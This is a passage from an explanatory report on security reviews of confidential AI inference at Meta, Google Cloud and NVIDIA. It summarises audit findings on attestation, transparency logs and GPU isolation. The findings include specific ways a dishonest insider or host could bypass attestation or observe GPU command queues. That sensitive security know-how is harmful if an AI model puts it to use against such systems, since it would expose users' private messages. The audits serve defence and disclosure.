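| Medium | 3 | 4 |
| Low | 4 | 4 |
| Informational | 4 | 12 |

These numbers do not show that Google's service was safer. At least four of Meta's eight high-severity problems concerned its AMD virtual machines and their attestation, and NCC Group did not examine the equivalent part of Google's system. The firms may also rate severity differently. NCC Group rates a possible large-scale breach as medium if it is difficult to carry out.

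The eight high-severity problems were:

| Problem | What could have happened | Meta's response |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation reports had no fresh value | An attacker could reuse one report and a set of stolen keys indefinitely | Each report now includes a random value from the user's connection |
| The app accepted the firmware version that the server reported | Broken old firmware could pass as new | The app compares the version with AMD's certificate |
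| Any genuine AMD processor could pass | An attacker could use a server in a laboratory | Meta restricts which processors the app trusts |
| Servers loaded unmeasured settings | An insider could add code that copied messages | Servers reject dangerous settings |
| Servers trusted unmeasured hardware tables from the host | A fake device could read protected memory | The start-up software verifies the tables |
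| Outsiders could not reproduce the server images | Nobody outside could match an image to its source code | Meta has made progress, but full reproducibility remains difficult |
| The log did not enforce its separate categories | An entry approved for one purpose might work for another | At least a partial fix |
| Servers running the models did not verify the GPU's attestation | A server could use a fake or unprotected GPU | The virtual machine now checks the GPU when it starts |

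Meta's virtual machine read a settings file after the processor had taken its measurements. A dishonest employee could have used that file to make programs load extra code when they started, through a standard Linux setting. That code could have sent every message to another server. WhatsApp would still have accepted the attestation report, because the measured software would not have changed.

The hardware tables, which the host supplies to tell a virtual machine what devices it has, caused a similar problem. A dishonest host could have described a fake device that could read and write protected memory. Trail of Bits recommends that developers either measure everything a protected server loads or treat it as hostile.

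Meta's fix for the firmware version works because AMD signs the version in the certificate, so an attacker who controls old firmware normally cannot change it. But the root seed that Shen and Qin extracted from AMD's Milan processors would give an attacker the key for a newer version, along with a genuine certificate.

Before launch, Meta fixed 16 of the 28 issues fully and four partly. The other eight were all of low or informational severity, and Trail of Bits published Meta's reasons for leaving them open. Meta has since addressed some of the less serious points. For instance, the reviewers noted that log entries never expired, and Meta's later design gives images and models expiry dates.

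A low severity rating can become outdated. Trail of Bits reported that splitting messages into tokens could leak users' data through the processor's cache, but rated the risk as informational. Less than a year later, other researchers used a leak in the same step to reconstruct prompts on Intel TDX. Meta uses AMD processors, so that attack may not work there, but Meta still has good reason to revisit the finding.

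Meta had also hired NCC Group in January 2025 to assess the security and privacy of the message-summary service. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) gives 21 findings. The source code review found no way to use messages for other purposes, but the report notes that the system's enforceable guarantees depend mainly on AMD's and NVIDIA's hardware, which is fairly new and has an imperfect record.

The two reviews are consistent because source code can limit what a server does with messages, while an unmeasured settings file lets an attacker bypass that code. NCC Group concluded that full transparency would require Meta to publish every file and program as open source and cover them all with attestation.

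### Attestation on Google Cloud

CENSUS examined the attestation of NVIDIA H100 GPUs and Intel TDX as a customer would encounter it. It rented machines in a Google Cloud private preview in 2025 and sent Google and Intel a draft of its report for comment. CENSUS does not name a client or sponsor.

Much of the work consisted of trying to reproduce the hashes in Intel's attestation reports.

| Component | What CENSUS could confirm |
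|---|---|
| The Intel program that signs attestation reports | A version built from public source code matched Intel's |
| The virtual machine's operating system | At least one measurement matched exactly |
| Google's firmware for the virtual machine | The hash could be reproduced, but Google did not publish the source code |
| Intel's TDX module, which isolates virtual machines | No public method existed for rebuilding it |

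The last two gaps matter because Google's firmware and Intel's module both start before the customer's software and could undermine it. In 2025, customers had to trust both without being able to rebuild them from source.

CENSUS also describes how Intel could falsify an attestation report without making a fake chip. Intel can derive the private key that certifies each processor's attestation key, so it could alter a report and sign it again, and the certificate chain would still be valid. CENSUS considers this unlikely, but no check on the lawyer's laptop would detect it.

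Some findings concerned ordinary reliability. When CENSUS installed a newer NVIDIA driver than the deployment guide specified, the virtual machine crashed. Customers may therefore have to wait for NVIDIA and the cloud provider to support the latest security fixes. CENSUS also could not partition the H100 for several customers, and did not establish why.

The report groups its findings under four headings and gives no severity ratings. Basic attestation worked as expected. CENSUS reported the bug it found in Intel's verification service. The report does not list any fixes. CENSUS tested how the evidence is produced and checked, but did not try to break the processor or GPU.

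### Reconstructing NVIDIA's design from outside

NVIDIA publishes the source code of its kernel driver but keeps the GPU's firmware and much of its other software closed. Researchers at IBM and Ohio State University worked out as much of the design as they could. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) is the first version of their study, which later became *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*.

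The researchers compared the driver's code with NVIDIA's patents and public talks, and added code to the driver to record its exchanges with an H100. They also replaced OpenSSL, the encryption library that NVIDIA's closed software uses, with a version that recorded each call. This let them see which keys the closed software used, even though they could not read its code.

Gu and colleagues identified six paths by which data or commands cross between the virtual machine and the GPU.

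| Path | Protection found | What the host could still see or change |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU's control processor | Encrypted contents | The state of the queue and details about each command |
| Small data transfers with that processor | Encrypted contents | Timing that hints at the size |
| Reports of memory errors | Encrypted contents | A counter that shows when a report arrives |
| Memory management | Encrypted or signed commands | Some queue positions and completion signals |
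| Clearing of GPU memory | Signed commands | The commands themselves and some completion signals |
| Users' GPU programs, including AI models | Probably encryption of data and code | Unknown, because the software is closed |

The queue of commands is easy to find, even in a virtual machine with a large memory, because its table of addresses begins with the table's own address. A malicious host can search memory for a page whose first value is that page's own address, then use the table to follow the queue. The host can often tell a command's type from the number of parts it has.

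To test for timing leaks, the researchers recorded 4,394 transfers between the driver and the control processor. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 8 to 256 bytes. The researchers suggested making every transfer take the same time or adding random delays.

None of these leaks exposed a prompt or a model's weights. Gu and colleagues conclude that NVIDIA protects bulk data but not always the information surrounding it.

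A host can change some of the pointers used for memory management, though the GPU rejects commands with invalid signatures. In 2025, Gu and colleagues treated this weakness as a way to interrupt the service, which NVIDIA does not promise to prevent. In the later version of their paper, they treat it more seriously, as a partial threat to the integrity of the computation.

The researchers sent all their findings to NVIDIA's product security team, but neither version of the study includes a reply. They noticed one improvement in a newer driver, which signs memory-clearing commands with a separate key, while the older driver reused another key. They do not link this change to their report. The newer driver also creates a key for encrypting these commands but does not yet use it, so NVIDIA may intend to encrypt them as well.

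### Who watches the logs

Each of these reviews covered a system at one point in time, but operators keep releasing new software, so somebody also has to keep watching the logs.

There is some evidence that people use Apple's log and the tools built around it. At least one outsider, Drinor, studied PCC's published software closely enough to find a serious flaw. Apple's program for certifying servers also compares each server's measurements with the log, but Apple runs that check itself. Neither is regular independent monitoring.

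NCC Group found that in 2025 auditors needed access to Google's internal systems to complete the checks on Google's log. Google's draft instructions did not explain how to recognise the genuine signing keys, so an auditor who followed them could have accepted a signature made with an attacker's key. The example in the instructions also did not check whether an entry was in Sigstore's public log.

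Google's checking tool also displayed whatever text it received, so an attacker who controlled the input could have made it print a false approval. Google later fixed this. NCC Group recommended regular automatic checks of the programs running on Google's servers. The public record Google released in September 2026 may have made outside checks easier.

Trail of Bits found that one check of private log entries in Meta's system could fail without warning. It also noted that the design relied on a single party, Cloudflare, to be honest.

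Andrew Miller's registry is clearer evidence of regular monitoring, but its daily tests mainly cover attestation, not how each new release handles prompts.

None of the reviews describes an outside group that inspects every new entry in Apple's, Google's or Meta's log. Such a group may exist, because anyone who can download a log can monitor it without saying so. Users would have better evidence if monitors published which releases they had examined and when.

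Full reviews take too long to repeat for every release. Trail of Bits needed 12 weeks of effort to review one version of Meta's service, and Meta's server images now expire within weeks. A monitor could more realistically compare each release with the previous one and send unusual changes to an expert, provided the operator publishes the files as well as their hashes.
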